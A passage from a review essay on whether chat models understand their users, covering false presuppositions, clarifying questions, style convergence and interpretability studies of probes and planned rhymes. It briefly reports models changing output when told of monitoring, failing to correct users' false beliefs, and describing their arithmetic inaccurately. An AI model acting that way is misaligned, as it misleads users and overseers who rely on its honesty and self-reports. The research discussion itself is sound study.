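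Sensitivity to the source is some evidence for the interpretive reading, since a hearer should weigh who is speaking. But *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that a wrong answer placed in the context with no speaker attached changed a model's answer 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% when one named speaker gave it. With no speaker, the model had no testimony to weigh, so the change looks much more like the copying of "EU" than like deference to a person.

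### False presuppositions

Users also make mistakes that nobody has pointed out yet. If someone asks how old the king of France is, a cooperative hearer says that France has no king. A hearer who answers "65" accommodates the mistake, in Lewis's sense. In the dinner conversation, the user might mistakenly assume that the stir-fry is now low in salt and ask how much more soy sauce they can add.

A model might accept a question's false premise because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, controlled for this by asking about the same fact in two ways. One of their facts is that the German party AfD favours permanent border controls within the European Union. They asked models directly whether this is true, and also asked a loaded question, whether voters resented the party's opposition to such controls. A model that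 answers the direct question correctly but accepts the loaded question's premise has the knowledge but fails to use it to correct the user.

Llama 3 8B answered the loaded question by saying that many voters were angry about the party's opposition, but GPT-4o rejected a similar question about whether the conservative parties wanted to abandon the euro. The three models in the experiment had considerable trouble correcting false beliefs. People have some trouble with this too, because contradicting others can embarrass them, and speakers in many cultures avoid doing so. So when a model doesn't object and leaves the user with a false belief, the cause may be misplaced politeness that it learned from human text.

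### Feeling understood

Asking questions helps people understand each other, so users may take an assistant's questions as a sign that it understands them. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, who each used an assistant for three everyday decisions. In one, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. One of the three recommendations met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. For example, the recommended lock might suit someone who wanted to install it themselves but take two weeks to arrive.

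| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant understood" what mattered to me (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups. The questions also did not make people better at telling good replies from bad ones. The gap in acceptance rates between correct and faulty replies was 24 points with questions and 22 without. People were more likely to accept a faulty reply when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it did not (43%), as if they thought the question had settled the whole topic.

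The researchers had prepared the questions and every paragraph of the replies, and software chose the paragraphs according to which options people clicked, so no model was interpreting these users at the time. The higher rating had some basis, because the replies did follow the preferences people had given, though the experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a better-fitting reply. But a lookup table was enough to produce the higher rating, so a user's impression is weak evidence that a model has understood. The impression also spreads from what the assistant got right to what it got wrong, so a user could feel well understood by a model that asks whether the grandmother likes fish and then suggests salted cod.

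### Why models seldom ask

Models rarely ask clarifying questions, and there are two obvious explanations. They may fail to detect that something is missing, or they may detect it and answer anyway because post-training rewarded immediate answers. Only the first would be a failure of interpretation.

The unsolvable problems partly support the second explanation. Even when the models gave a wrong answer, they often mentioned the difficulty, from 42% of the time for Phi-4 to 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (These figures come from a simple classifier that was right about 75% of the time.) A model that states that a number is missing and then supplies an answer anyway has detected the problem. Lachenmaier and colleagues attribute such answers to training on human feedback, which is plausible, but they did not test it. This training may not be the only cause, since Shaikh and colleagues cite evidence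 that models tend to simply carry out requests even before they are trained to follow instructions.

Zhang and colleagues also blame post-training. Their main evidence is that a prompt encouraging questions made Qwen3.5-27B ask about nearly half of the vaguest requests, so they conclude that the ability was there and that training had suppressed it. But the prompt also made the model ask about nearly half of the requests that were already complete. Psychologists use a measure called *d*′ to separate what someone can tell apart from how readily they respond:

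*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *H* is the share of vague requests that lead to a question, *F* is the share of complete requests that do, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A value of 0 means that the model does not distinguish the two at all. The figures for the vaguest requests give the following:

| Qwen3.5-27B | Asks if vague | Asks if complete | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
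| As released | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.1 |
| With the prompt | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.1 |
| After special training | 91.2% | 5.2% | 3.0 |

The prompt made the model ask more often but did not improve its choice of when to ask. We would expect this if the model did not detect the missing information, or at least did not use what it detected to decide. Training that rewarded questions for bringing out what the user had left unsaid made a large difference, but it could have taught the model either to detect missing information or to act on what it already detected. The trained model may also have learned what Zhang and colleagues' vague requests typically look like. On ambiguous factual questions from another source, it asked only 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%.

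The evidence is mixed, and the answer may depend on what is wrong with the request. An impossible detail, such as a negative number of crayons, appears in the text itself, but to notice that a detail is missing, a model first has to work out what information it needs.

A better experiment would ask the model directly what the user has said. Researchers could write two versions of the dinner conversation, one in which the user says that the grandmother lives and eats alone and one that omits this. They would let the model reply to each version, then ask it in a separate copy of the conversation whether the user has said how many people will eat. If the model answers correctly both times but never asks the user for the missing number, it can detect the gap, and training that rewards quick answers is the more likely cause of its silence. If it answers "one" both times, it has not detected the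 gap. Researchers could then run the same pair on the model as it was before post-training, and look for an internal signal of the missing information in case the model's answers are wrong. They could also reward the model for asking about missing details in travel plans and see whether it starts asking about dinners. If a little of that training carried over widely, the model could probably detect the gaps already.

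## Comparisons with human speakers on style and register

A speaker's style can also show whether they have a particular listener in mind. A doctor who explains the same diagnosis to a colleague and then to the patient changes register, a way of speaking suited to a situation or audience, such as formal, casual or technical. Chat models also change register, but not always to suit a particular listener.

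Suppose the user in the dinner conversation writes in lowercase and slang. If they ask for a formal version of the menu and the model writes one, it has followed a request. If its replies become slangy without anyone asking, its style has drifted towards the user's, which linguists call convergence. If the user mentions that the grandmother will cook from a printout, and the model writes out each step in plain, complete sentences, it has adapted its register to the reader. Only this last case clearly requires the model to take its audience into account, because nobody asked for plain sentences and convergence would have produced slang.

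The sociolinguist Allan Bell argued in 1984 that people change their style mainly to suit whoever they think is listening, and called this audience design. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) applies the theory to language models and reports that they wrote longer messages when the prompt mentioned an audience, and used a more varied vocabulary when the prompt mentioned monitoring.

### Obeying and drifting

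In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished between models following instructions and drifting in style. They wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and rewrote each in other varieties and styles, keeping the content the same. A model's score is 1 if its replies to two versions differ as much as the versions do, and 0 if they do not differ at all. Phrases that a reply copies from the request do not count.

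Before post-training, Olmo 2 7B scored 0.171 for British spelling. After the model was trained on preferences between replies, this fell to 0.058, and its score for informal style was only 0.009. It still matched formal requests somewhat, at 0.141. By default, it used features of African American English at about 1% of the rate in authentic text, but it could reach 57% of that rate when the researchers asked it to reply in the user's variety.

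The two can also conflict. Kou and colleagues trained a smaller Olmo model to match users' dialects, and its replies then contained some dialect even after an explicit request for Standard English. (Camassa and Shiller's scripted replies likewise pulled models away from a style the user had asked for.)

Models can struggle to follow a request that names an audience instead of a style. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) tested whether models' answers became more complex as the intended reader became more expert. On one measure, GPT-5.1's answers changed in the right direction only 32% of the time when the readers ranged from college students to senior researchers, and 51% when they ranged from children to experts. *ELI-Why* (2025) found that explanations selected by ordinary people suited the intended level of education 79% of the time, more often than explanations written by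 models. The models were told who the reader was, so the difficulty was in working out what that reader needed.

### Replacing one speaker in a human conversation

*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) compares models' convergence with people's by having 16 models take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues. In one dialogue, a hotel guest orders breakfast and the other speaker asks when to bring it. The guest originally answered, "About seven thirty", and a small Llama model wrote "At 7:30 AM." The researchers measured how closely each model's reply, the original human reply and a random line from another conversation resembled the previous message.

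The models were base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The dialogues came from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday conversations written for language learners. The table shows results for the everyday conversations.

| Reply | Words not in the previous message | Overlap in names |
|---|---|---|
| Original human reply | 75.7% | 1.5% |
| Random line | 78.9% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 67.6% | 1.7% |
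| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 73.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 68.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, post-trained | 76.1% | 6.7% |

In 38 of the 48 combinations of model and type of dialogue, the models reused significantly more of their partner's words than people did. Post-trained models generally reused fewer of their partner's words than base models did, and were often closer to people. The exception was names, which post-trained models repeated far more than people did in everyday conversations and films.

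Blevins and colleagues also report that models often match the length of the previous message too closely, but that result is doubtful. Their appendix lists identical length scores for films and radio interviews for all 16 models, which must be a copying error.

Some of the matching in grammatical words is not really convergence either, because the score counts two messages as similar if neither contains a certain kind of word. When a customer said "I will take ten", the human florist offered to add "some baby's breath", while a base Llama model asked, "Do you want them delivered?" The model's reply scored as a better match because, like the customer's message, it had no quantifier such as "some". But that model used few quantifiers whether or not its partner had just used one.

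People's replies resembled their own earlier messages more than their partner's, and on most measures the models' replies followed the same alternating pattern. Copying whatever came last would not easily explain this, so the models were keeping the two speakers' styles apart to some extent, at least when they had an existing speaker to imitate.

### Real conversations in eight languages

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, looked at real conversations with ChatGPT from WildChat and used a measure that avoids the problem with quantifiers. For a feature such as a particular noun, convergence is

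*P*(reply has the feature | partner's message has it) − *P*(reply has the feature).

Suppose that 20 of 100 user messages contain the word "recipe". The model uses "recipe" in 14 of its replies to those 20 messages and in 4 of its replies to the other 80. The probability that a reply contains "recipe" is 14/20 = 0.70 when the user's message contains it and 18/100 = 0.18 across all replies, so convergence is 0.70 − 0.18 = 0.52. If the model used "recipe" equally often whatever the user wrote, convergence would be 0.

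Blevins averaged this measure over 100 common nouns, and separately over nine classes of function words, such as pronouns, articles and negations. The English results follow.

| Who converges | Nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT towards its users | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| Users towards ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| People giving technical support | 0.103 | 0.020 |

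ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages. Its noun scores ranged from 0.360 in Turkish to 0.590 in Chinese, while users' scores stayed between 0.107 and 0.144. Users adapted their language to ChatGPT much as people do with each other. But the logs come only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they do not show how much current models converge.

Blevins concludes that the model greatly overconverges, but much of the difference in nouns may come from the length and purpose of its replies. According to the corpus totals, a message and its reply together averaged about 430 tokens in the English ChatGPT logs and 40 in the technical support chats. Suppose someone asks about a file, and one word in a hundred of the answer is "file". A 20-word answer would contain the word 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰), and a 300-word answer 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Two speakers who use the word at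 the same rate would therefore get very different scores if their answers differed this much in length.

Blevins tried to limit the measure to real choices of wording by using nouns with at least one synonym. But the English list includes "file", "code" and "function", which are hard to avoid when answering a question about them. Kou and colleagues held content constant and found little matching of informal style or dialect, which also suggests that much of the convergence in nouns comes from staying on topic. The results for function words are less open to this objection. Even without negations, where the gap was largest, the model's average was 0.050 and its users' was 0.029.

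Convergence did not consistently rise or fall during these conversations. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) studied 1,319 conversations with the newer GPT-4o and found that the model adapted strongly at the start, then levelled off. Users gradually came to use personal pronouns more like the model did.

### Two models in conversation

Models also converge in grammar. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave GPT-4o 17 personas with different speaking styles and had every pair discuss what makes a day good. They took grammatical structures from the second half of each conversation and checked whether the other speaker had used them in the first half. For comparison, they looked for the same structures in unrelated conversations.

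With GPT-4o, the odds of finding a structure of average frequency were about 22% higher in the same conversation than in an unrelated one. In 650 phone calls between people, the odds were about 26% higher. On this measure, GPT-4o converged about as much as people do.

In a second experiment, Kandra and colleagues generated about 500 conversations between the same two personas and found that their grammar became steadily more alike. Both speakers were GPT-4o, so they could have lost their personas and returned to the same default style without adapting to each other. That explanation does not work for the first experiment, because a return to the default style would have made unrelated conversations more alike too.

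### Does matching mean copying?

Blevins and colleagues suspect that models converge for a different reason from people. Most documents in the training data have a consistent style, often because they have a single author, so a model learns to continue in the style it has been given. Kandra and colleagues similarly suggest that GPT-4o's replies depend on a word-for-word record of the conversation that no person could remember. Both explanations are plausible, though neither study examined a model's internal workings. A model that matches its partner more than a person would is not necessarily only copying.

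People also match each other's language without meaning to. The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that hearing a word or construction makes a speaker more likely to use it, and that this automatic process, called priming, is largely why partners in a dialogue come to speak alike. Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues (2025) review the evidence in *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* In one experiment, people described pictures after hearing someone else describe one. They reused the other person's sentence structure about 80% of the time when the verb was the same, and 65% when it was different. This reuse is not evidence that they failed to understand the pictures.

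Automatic matching does not count against understanding, in people or in models. A model can copy and infer at the same time, so strong convergence is little evidence of whether it also keeps track of what the user wants. Weaker convergence does not show that a model understands more, either. Chen, Guan and Jeong cite research in which people's words and sentence structures became less similar during a conversation even as they understood each other better.

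Human convergence is not entirely automatic, though. Knoeferle and colleagues report that people match a computer more closely when they believe it is simple, as if to make sure it can follow them. A comparable experiment with a model would keep the partner's messages the same and change only what the model is told about the partner. None of the convergence studies above did this.

### When the user's style is the wrong one to match

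Imitation and audience design lead to different replies when a user's style is misleading. A ten-year-old who loves chemistry may use textbook vocabulary to ask about an experiment, and a reply in the same vocabulary could leave out the safety advice a child needs. Someone in serious distress may write about it as a joke. No published experiment seems to test directly whether models respond to the person instead of the style in either case.

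The nearest work on distress establishes little about this. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) includes a reply to a message that mentions death in metaphors. The reply is warm about the writer's thoughts on life but misses the possibility that the writer is at risk. One would expect this mistake from a model that only matched the tone, but it is a single example. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses simulated users who may joke when they are mildly distressed. To isolate the effect of joking, researchers would have to compare these users with others who describe the same distress plainly.

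Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, analysed more than 30,000 older conversations with companion chatbots, which users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They found that the chatbots closely mirrored users' emotions, including anger, even when this may not have helped. However, people probably post their more striking conversations, and some may have wanted an angry character.

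*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested models on the same questions with no sign of the user's age, with an indirect sign, or with a statement that the user was aged 7 to 11. Every model's replies suited children better with the indirect sign than with none, and better still with the stated age. On average, the indirect sign improved replies by 0.89 points, about half the 1.67-point improvement from stating the age. This is some of the best evidence that models can adapt a reply to a listener who hasn't been described to them. If the indirect signs included childish wording, though, some of the improvement could come from matching that wording.

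Models do not always adapt their replies to a user's stated age as they should. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), models received requests for recommendations and a note that the user was a teenager. Their replies were less suitable for a teenager when the request lacked a warning word such as "explicit" or "vulgar". For one small model, this remained true when the note gave an exact age or said that the user was in high school. A model that consistently took the user's age into account should not need the warning word, so these models seem to have relied partly on the wording of the request.

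Speech allows a cleaner test, because a child and an adult can say the same words. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) tested models on requests for help with activities that are safe for adults but risky for unsupervised children. The models tended to overlook the voice and could give a child instructions suitable only for an adult.

A model may fail to adapt because it has not detected the cue. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested this by asking eight speech models to label the speaker's tone. When the words were neutral, the models recognized a mildly frustrated voice in at most 3.1% of recordings. People who heard short excerpts recognized it 56% of the time, though they also heard frustration in 25% of the neutral excerpts. The models recognized frustrated wording far more often. An unchanged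 reply to a frustrated voice therefore does not show that a model judged its usual style suitable.

The reply that most closely matches a user's dialect is often not the most suitable. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of several dialects compared pairs of replies and strongly preferred those without features, such as "like" as a filler, that seemed natural from a user but wrong from an assistant. Black Americans in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) wanted at least the option of replies in African American English. A model may please some of these people by answering everyone in Standard English, but this requires no understanding of any of them.

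Telling a model what kind of person the writer is can also lead it to stereotype. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5, continue Reddit posts by people of lower and higher social status. Given only the opening of a post, the models used words of similar length for both groups. When the prompt stated the writer's status, all four exaggerated the real difference, using shorter words than the lower-status writers did and longer words than the higher-status writers did.

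These models were imitating a writer, not addressing a reader, but the same thing could happen with the grandmother's printout. A model might simplify the recipes only because the word "grandmother" suggests simple language. If the user had mentioned earlier that the grandmother ran a restaurant for thirty years, a model that took this into account would write "deglaze the pan" without explaining it. The model would also need to track whom each detail describes. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) identifies this as a difficulty in estimating a user's age, since a clue may be about the user's parent or child. The grandmother's experience is a reason to use kitchen terms in the printout, but the user may still need to be told what "deglaze" means.

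## Studies of the model's internal workings

Two chat models might write the grandmother's recipes in equally plain sentences, one because it inferred that she will read them and the other only in response to the word "grandmother". Researchers might be able to tell the two models apart from their internal activity, but not from these replies. The same is true of a model that keeps a record of what the user wants and a model that applies the "forget that" rule, unless the conversation reaches a case where the rule fails.

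Researchers study internal activity in two main ways. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from the activity. The activity at one position in one layer is a long list of numbers, **x**. A linear probe calculates

**w** · **x** + *b*,

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. A positive result means that the information is present. The other way is to intervene, which means changing the activity and checking whether the reply changes too.

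*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) retells a story that illustrates the difference between finding information in a model and showing that the model uses it. Two friends play Othello by a window, calling out their moves, and a crow outside starts calling out legal moves too. They find seeds on its perch, laid out like the current board. A successful probe is like finding the seeds. It shows that the information is there, but the crow might never look at it. If someone rearranges the seeds and the crow then calls a move that is legal only on the rearranged board, the crow must be using them.

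### A signal for missing information

Chat models rarely ask for missing details, and a probe might help explain why by showing whether they detect that anything is missing. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on conversations in which the user reveals a task one detail at a time. In one, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter and sells the rest for $2 each, so she raises 72 × ¾ × $2 = $108. The conversation counts as incomplete until the user has given every detail the answer requires. The 423 conversations contain 1,661 points at which a probe has to predict whether something is still missing.

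The researchers measured success with AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen incomplete point a higher score for missing information than a randomly chosen complete one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. In four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the probes scored 0.925 to 0.935. The models' internal states seem to indicate very well when information is missing.

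But position in the conversation, as a share of its total length, scored 0.934 by itself. Conversations start incomplete and usually become complete near the end, so any measure that tracks progress will score well. Kamiński and colleagues therefore also made comparisons within the same turn, such as third messages with other third messages.

| What the judgment uses | All turns | Same turn only |
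|---|---|---|
| The model's internal activity (probe) | 0.925–0.935 | 0.76–0.86 |
| Share of the conversation that has passed | 0.934 | 0.70–0.88 |
| Words in the user's messages | 0.91 | 0.79 |

The comparison with position is a little unfair because the share of the conversation that has passed depends on its final length, which isn't available to the model. The comparison with words gives a stronger reason to doubt the probe results, since a classifier that only weighed the words in the user's messages did about as well as the average probe. A model's activity contains information about the words it has received, so the probes may have detected only that.

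The evidence from single messages is better. One set of questions contains pairs of nearly identical mathematics problems, one of which cannot be answered. The word classifier was useless on this set, with an AUROC of 0.24, whereas probes averaged 0.94 to 0.98 across four sets, including this one. Models seem to detect when a problem stated all at once is missing information. However, probes trained on single messages did not generalize to conversations. At the layers where they had worked best, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of the four models, and they usually classified a conversation as complete a turn or two too early.

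Kamiński and colleagues also used the conversation probes to decide when a model should ask a question. In the muffin conversation, Qwen3.5 asked how many muffins were on each tray and what they cost. The probe then failed to detect that the donation was missing, so the model answered $144. When the user mentioned the donation, the model corrected its answer to $108. Such early answers did little harm in these conversations, unlike those in the snowball experiments.

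Better detection would not have helped Qwen3.5 much. It succeeded in 72.1% of conversations when given a perfect signal of when information was missing, compared with 76.4% with no signal. Its main difficulty seems to be using the answers it gets. The researchers never changed the activity that the probes read, so the study doesn't show whether the models use it.

### Planned rhymes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model from 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognizable word or idea. When they asked Claude for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its second line ended in "rabbit".

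A model could write the second line of a rhyming couplet word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the ending first and write towards it. The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. When they tried the change at different positions, it had an effect only at the line break.

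Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the team set out to show that Claude did not plan its rhymes, but found that it did. When the researchers inserted the concept "green" into the model's internal state, Claude ended the line with "green" and changed the words before it to fit. This is hard to explain if the model only ever works out the next word, and it is a clear counterexample to the argument that a system trained to predict the next token cannot look further ahead.

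Lindsey and colleagues caution that they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The model was also planning its own text, which required no interpretation of what the user meant beyond the request for a couplet.

Another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues more closely resembles revising a dinner plan, because one piece of information depends on another. They asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active, and Claude answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer became "Sacramento", so changing the state had also changed the capital. However, they also found a shortcut that led from Dallas to Austin directly, operating alongside the route through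 Texas.

### Information that is present but unused

Later studies of rhyming show that probes can be misleading. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word at the end of a couplet from the model's activity at the line break. The probes worked well in the largest model of each of three families. To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui copied activity from one couplet into another. If the first line ended in "fright", for example, they replaced the activity at one position with activity from a version of the line that ended in "fear". If the model then ended the second line with "appear", they counted it as following the new rhyme.

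The table shows how often the second line followed the new rhyme, depending on where the researchers made the replacement.

| Model | At the last word of the first line | At the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma used the information at the line break. Qwen and Llama also had it there, but they kept attending to the word they had to rhyme with. Ma and Rui suggest that attention may put information at the line break without any later step using it. In Gemma, they traced most of the effect to five attention heads that move information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. The comparison between models used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference is far too large for that to matter much.

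The same could happen in the dinner conversation. After the user says to forget the vegetarian week, a probe might detect "meat is fine" in the model's activity, but the model might still base its reply on the meatless menu.

Planning seems to depend on size, but the Llama result shows that size is not enough. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), changing the rhyme features of models with 8 and 14 billion parameters also altered the words leading up to the rhyme more than ordinary random sampling did, but this was not true of much smaller models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports weaker signs of planning even in the smallest models it tested. Changing a model's activity at the last word worked in every model, but changing it at the line break worked only in some, including Gemma 3 27B.

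Interventions can also give misleading results. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Claude result in open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a new rhyme worked only at the very end of the prompt, just before the model wrote the rhyming word, and the effect was strong enough to change the text in only two of seven set-ups. Random changes also had most of their effect there, though it was much weaker. An intervention at that position can push a word directly into the output even if the model has no plan.

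Jacopin's intervention at the line break made the added word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and did not change the rhyme. Jacopin calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, because the models and the tools for reading them were far smaller than Anthropic's. The experiment shows that an intervention is good evidence of a plan when it acts well before the planned word and the words in between adapt to it.

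### Tracking facts that change

A user's requirements change during a conversation, unlike a rhyme, which stays fixed once the model has chosen it. In Othello, the discs already on the board also change, because one move can flip many of them. The list of moves may show that black played on a square whose disc has since turned white, just as the transcript still contains the word "vegetarian" after the user has dropped that requirement.

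Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of Othello moves, tracked which discs had been flipped. Beckmann and Queloz report that it still made legal moves after researchers had removed a quarter of all possible games from its training. Simple linear probes failed to find black and white discs in the model's internal activity, but succeeded when researchers looked instead for discs belonging to the current player and to the opponent. Near the end of a game, the model relied less on its internal representation of the board, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough.

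A probe may also learn to do the task itself, in which case its success reveals nothing about the model. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes how Charles Jin, a researcher at MIT, tested for this. Jin trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot, and a probe could read the robot's position and direction from the model's activity. Jin then changed what the commands meant. If the probe had been working out the robot's movements from the commands, it should have adapted to the new meanings, but it did not. The position and direction therefore seem to have come from the model.

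The same article reports a failure that is more worrying for plan revision. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi journeys in New York, and it produced usable routes. But the map they reconstructed from its internal activity included nonexistent flyovers and connections between streets. These errors did little harm until a prompt included a closure or diversion, when the model could suggest impossible routes. A chat model's record of the dinner plan could similarly work well enough until the user changes something.

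A model can also fail because it completes one step too late to use the result in the next. To find the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model first has to identify Stevie Wonder and then look up his mother. Mor Geva's group found that models readily identified the singer, but sometimes too late in their layers to use the name for the second step. A model might fail to connect the grandmother's diet with soy sauce for the same reason, even though it has learned about both, but written reasoning should help.

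### Directions that change during a conversation

Many researchers think that models represent a concept as a direction in their internal activity. Activity further along that direction represents more of the concept, or represents it more strongly. Researchers can change what a model does by adding to its activity along a direction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, cite work by Stolfo and colleagues on using this method to make models follow instructions better. Such a direction would be a natural place to look for a record of what the user has asked for, but Lampinen and colleagues caution that these representations can change dramatically over a conversation.

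Researchers found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. Some of the questions they used to find it followed an instruction to answer everything wrongly because it was "opposite day", so the direction could not simply reflect which answer the model was about to give. They then gave the model ready-made conversations, including one in which the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

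After this conversation, the direction still separated true from false answers to basic science questions, but for questions about chakras it had reversed, with false answers now on the "true" side. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the direction swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Science fiction stories clearly presented as fiction had much less effect.

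Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role, and doubt that its beliefs had changed. Either way, the result is a problem for anyone trying to track how a model represents a user's wishes through a long conversation. A direction that represents "the user wants this" in the first message may represent something else by the tenth. In some cases, increasing activity along the same direction had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation.

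There seems to be no published study of what happens inside a model when a user revises a request. The nearest result comes from the chakra conversation, where the direction moved part of the way back after Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the assistant criticized its earlier claims. But the assistant was reconsidering facts there, not responding to a changed request. Intent-Eval's matched conversations would suit such a study, but Chen and colleagues scored only the final replies.

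### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models can have some kinds of understanding. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three tiers:

1. **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of the same thing.
2. **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts and keeps track of those that change.
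3. **Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule that explains them.

Some researchers' main example of conceptual understanding is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates for descriptions in different languages and for pictures, and it responds most strongly to that bridge. When researchers raised its activity to ten times the normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes, which a probe alone could not have shown.

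The main evidence for state-of-the-world understanding is Othello-GPT. For principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz cite a small model that learned to add as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 is one full turn of 113 plus 13. The model first memorized the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the new sums right.

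Researchers found that the model had learned to treat each number as an angle and to add angles with the formula

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and its counterpart for sines. A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the model never has to subtract 113. One such circle gives nearly the same score to the right answer and its neighbours, so the model combines five circles that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. This is much more like using a formula than looking up an answer in a table.

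Models combine neat mechanisms like this one with shortcuts, and Beckmann and Queloz call the combination a "motley mix". To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of the answer along one internal path and works out the last digit along another. When asked how it did the sum, it describes carrying the one, the method taught at school, instead of these two paths. A model's explanation of how it arrived at a menu could be equally unreliable.

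Beckmann and Queloz compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and rarely consult one another. Many mechanisms contribute to the output, and others can override a good one. For example, what a model has learned about the world can override its general method for logical arguments. So finding a good mechanism in a model does not show that that mechanism produced a particular reply, and behaviour that would be a sign of understanding in a person may not be one in a model.

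People rely on shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can also override them and look for a few simple principles that explain many facts, whereas a model has little central control over its many mechanisms. This difference may be smaller for models that check their own work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid its calculations after an objection and corrected faulty ones, which looks like a modest ability to override a first answer.

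Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish crystallized understanding, which a model acquires in training, as with the clock arithmetic, from fluid understanding, which requires it to discover a new principle while solving a problem. Forming what Davidson calls a passing theory takes a more fluid kind of understanding, because the hearer has to work out during the conversation that "Sunday dinner" can refer to Wednesday's stew. Beckmann and Queloz report that such discoveries were harder for language models than for people, but the tests they cite date from 2025 or earlier.

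### Tracking facts and understanding a speaker

These mechanisms have little to do with what a speaker means. In Othello, the moves and the rules completely determine the board, so a model that applies the rules correctly always has the right position. But a user's words can fit more than one intention. "Forget that" might cancel the whole vegetarian week or only a question about lentils. A model could track every dish, price and gram of salt perfectly and still choose the wrong meaning.

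Beckmann and Queloz do not discuss this objection. The closest they come is a reply to a sceptic who doubts that Othello-GPT represents the board. The sceptic argues that a classifier could find jet streams in a climate model's data, but nobody would claim that the climate model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz answer that Othello-GPT stores the board in a form that a simple probe can read, that the layout of this information resembles the real board, and that changing it changes the model's moves. They acknowledge that the probing method may be responsible for some of the resemblance. This is a good case that the model represents a board and uses it, but a board has no intentions, so the case does not show that a model can represent what a user means.

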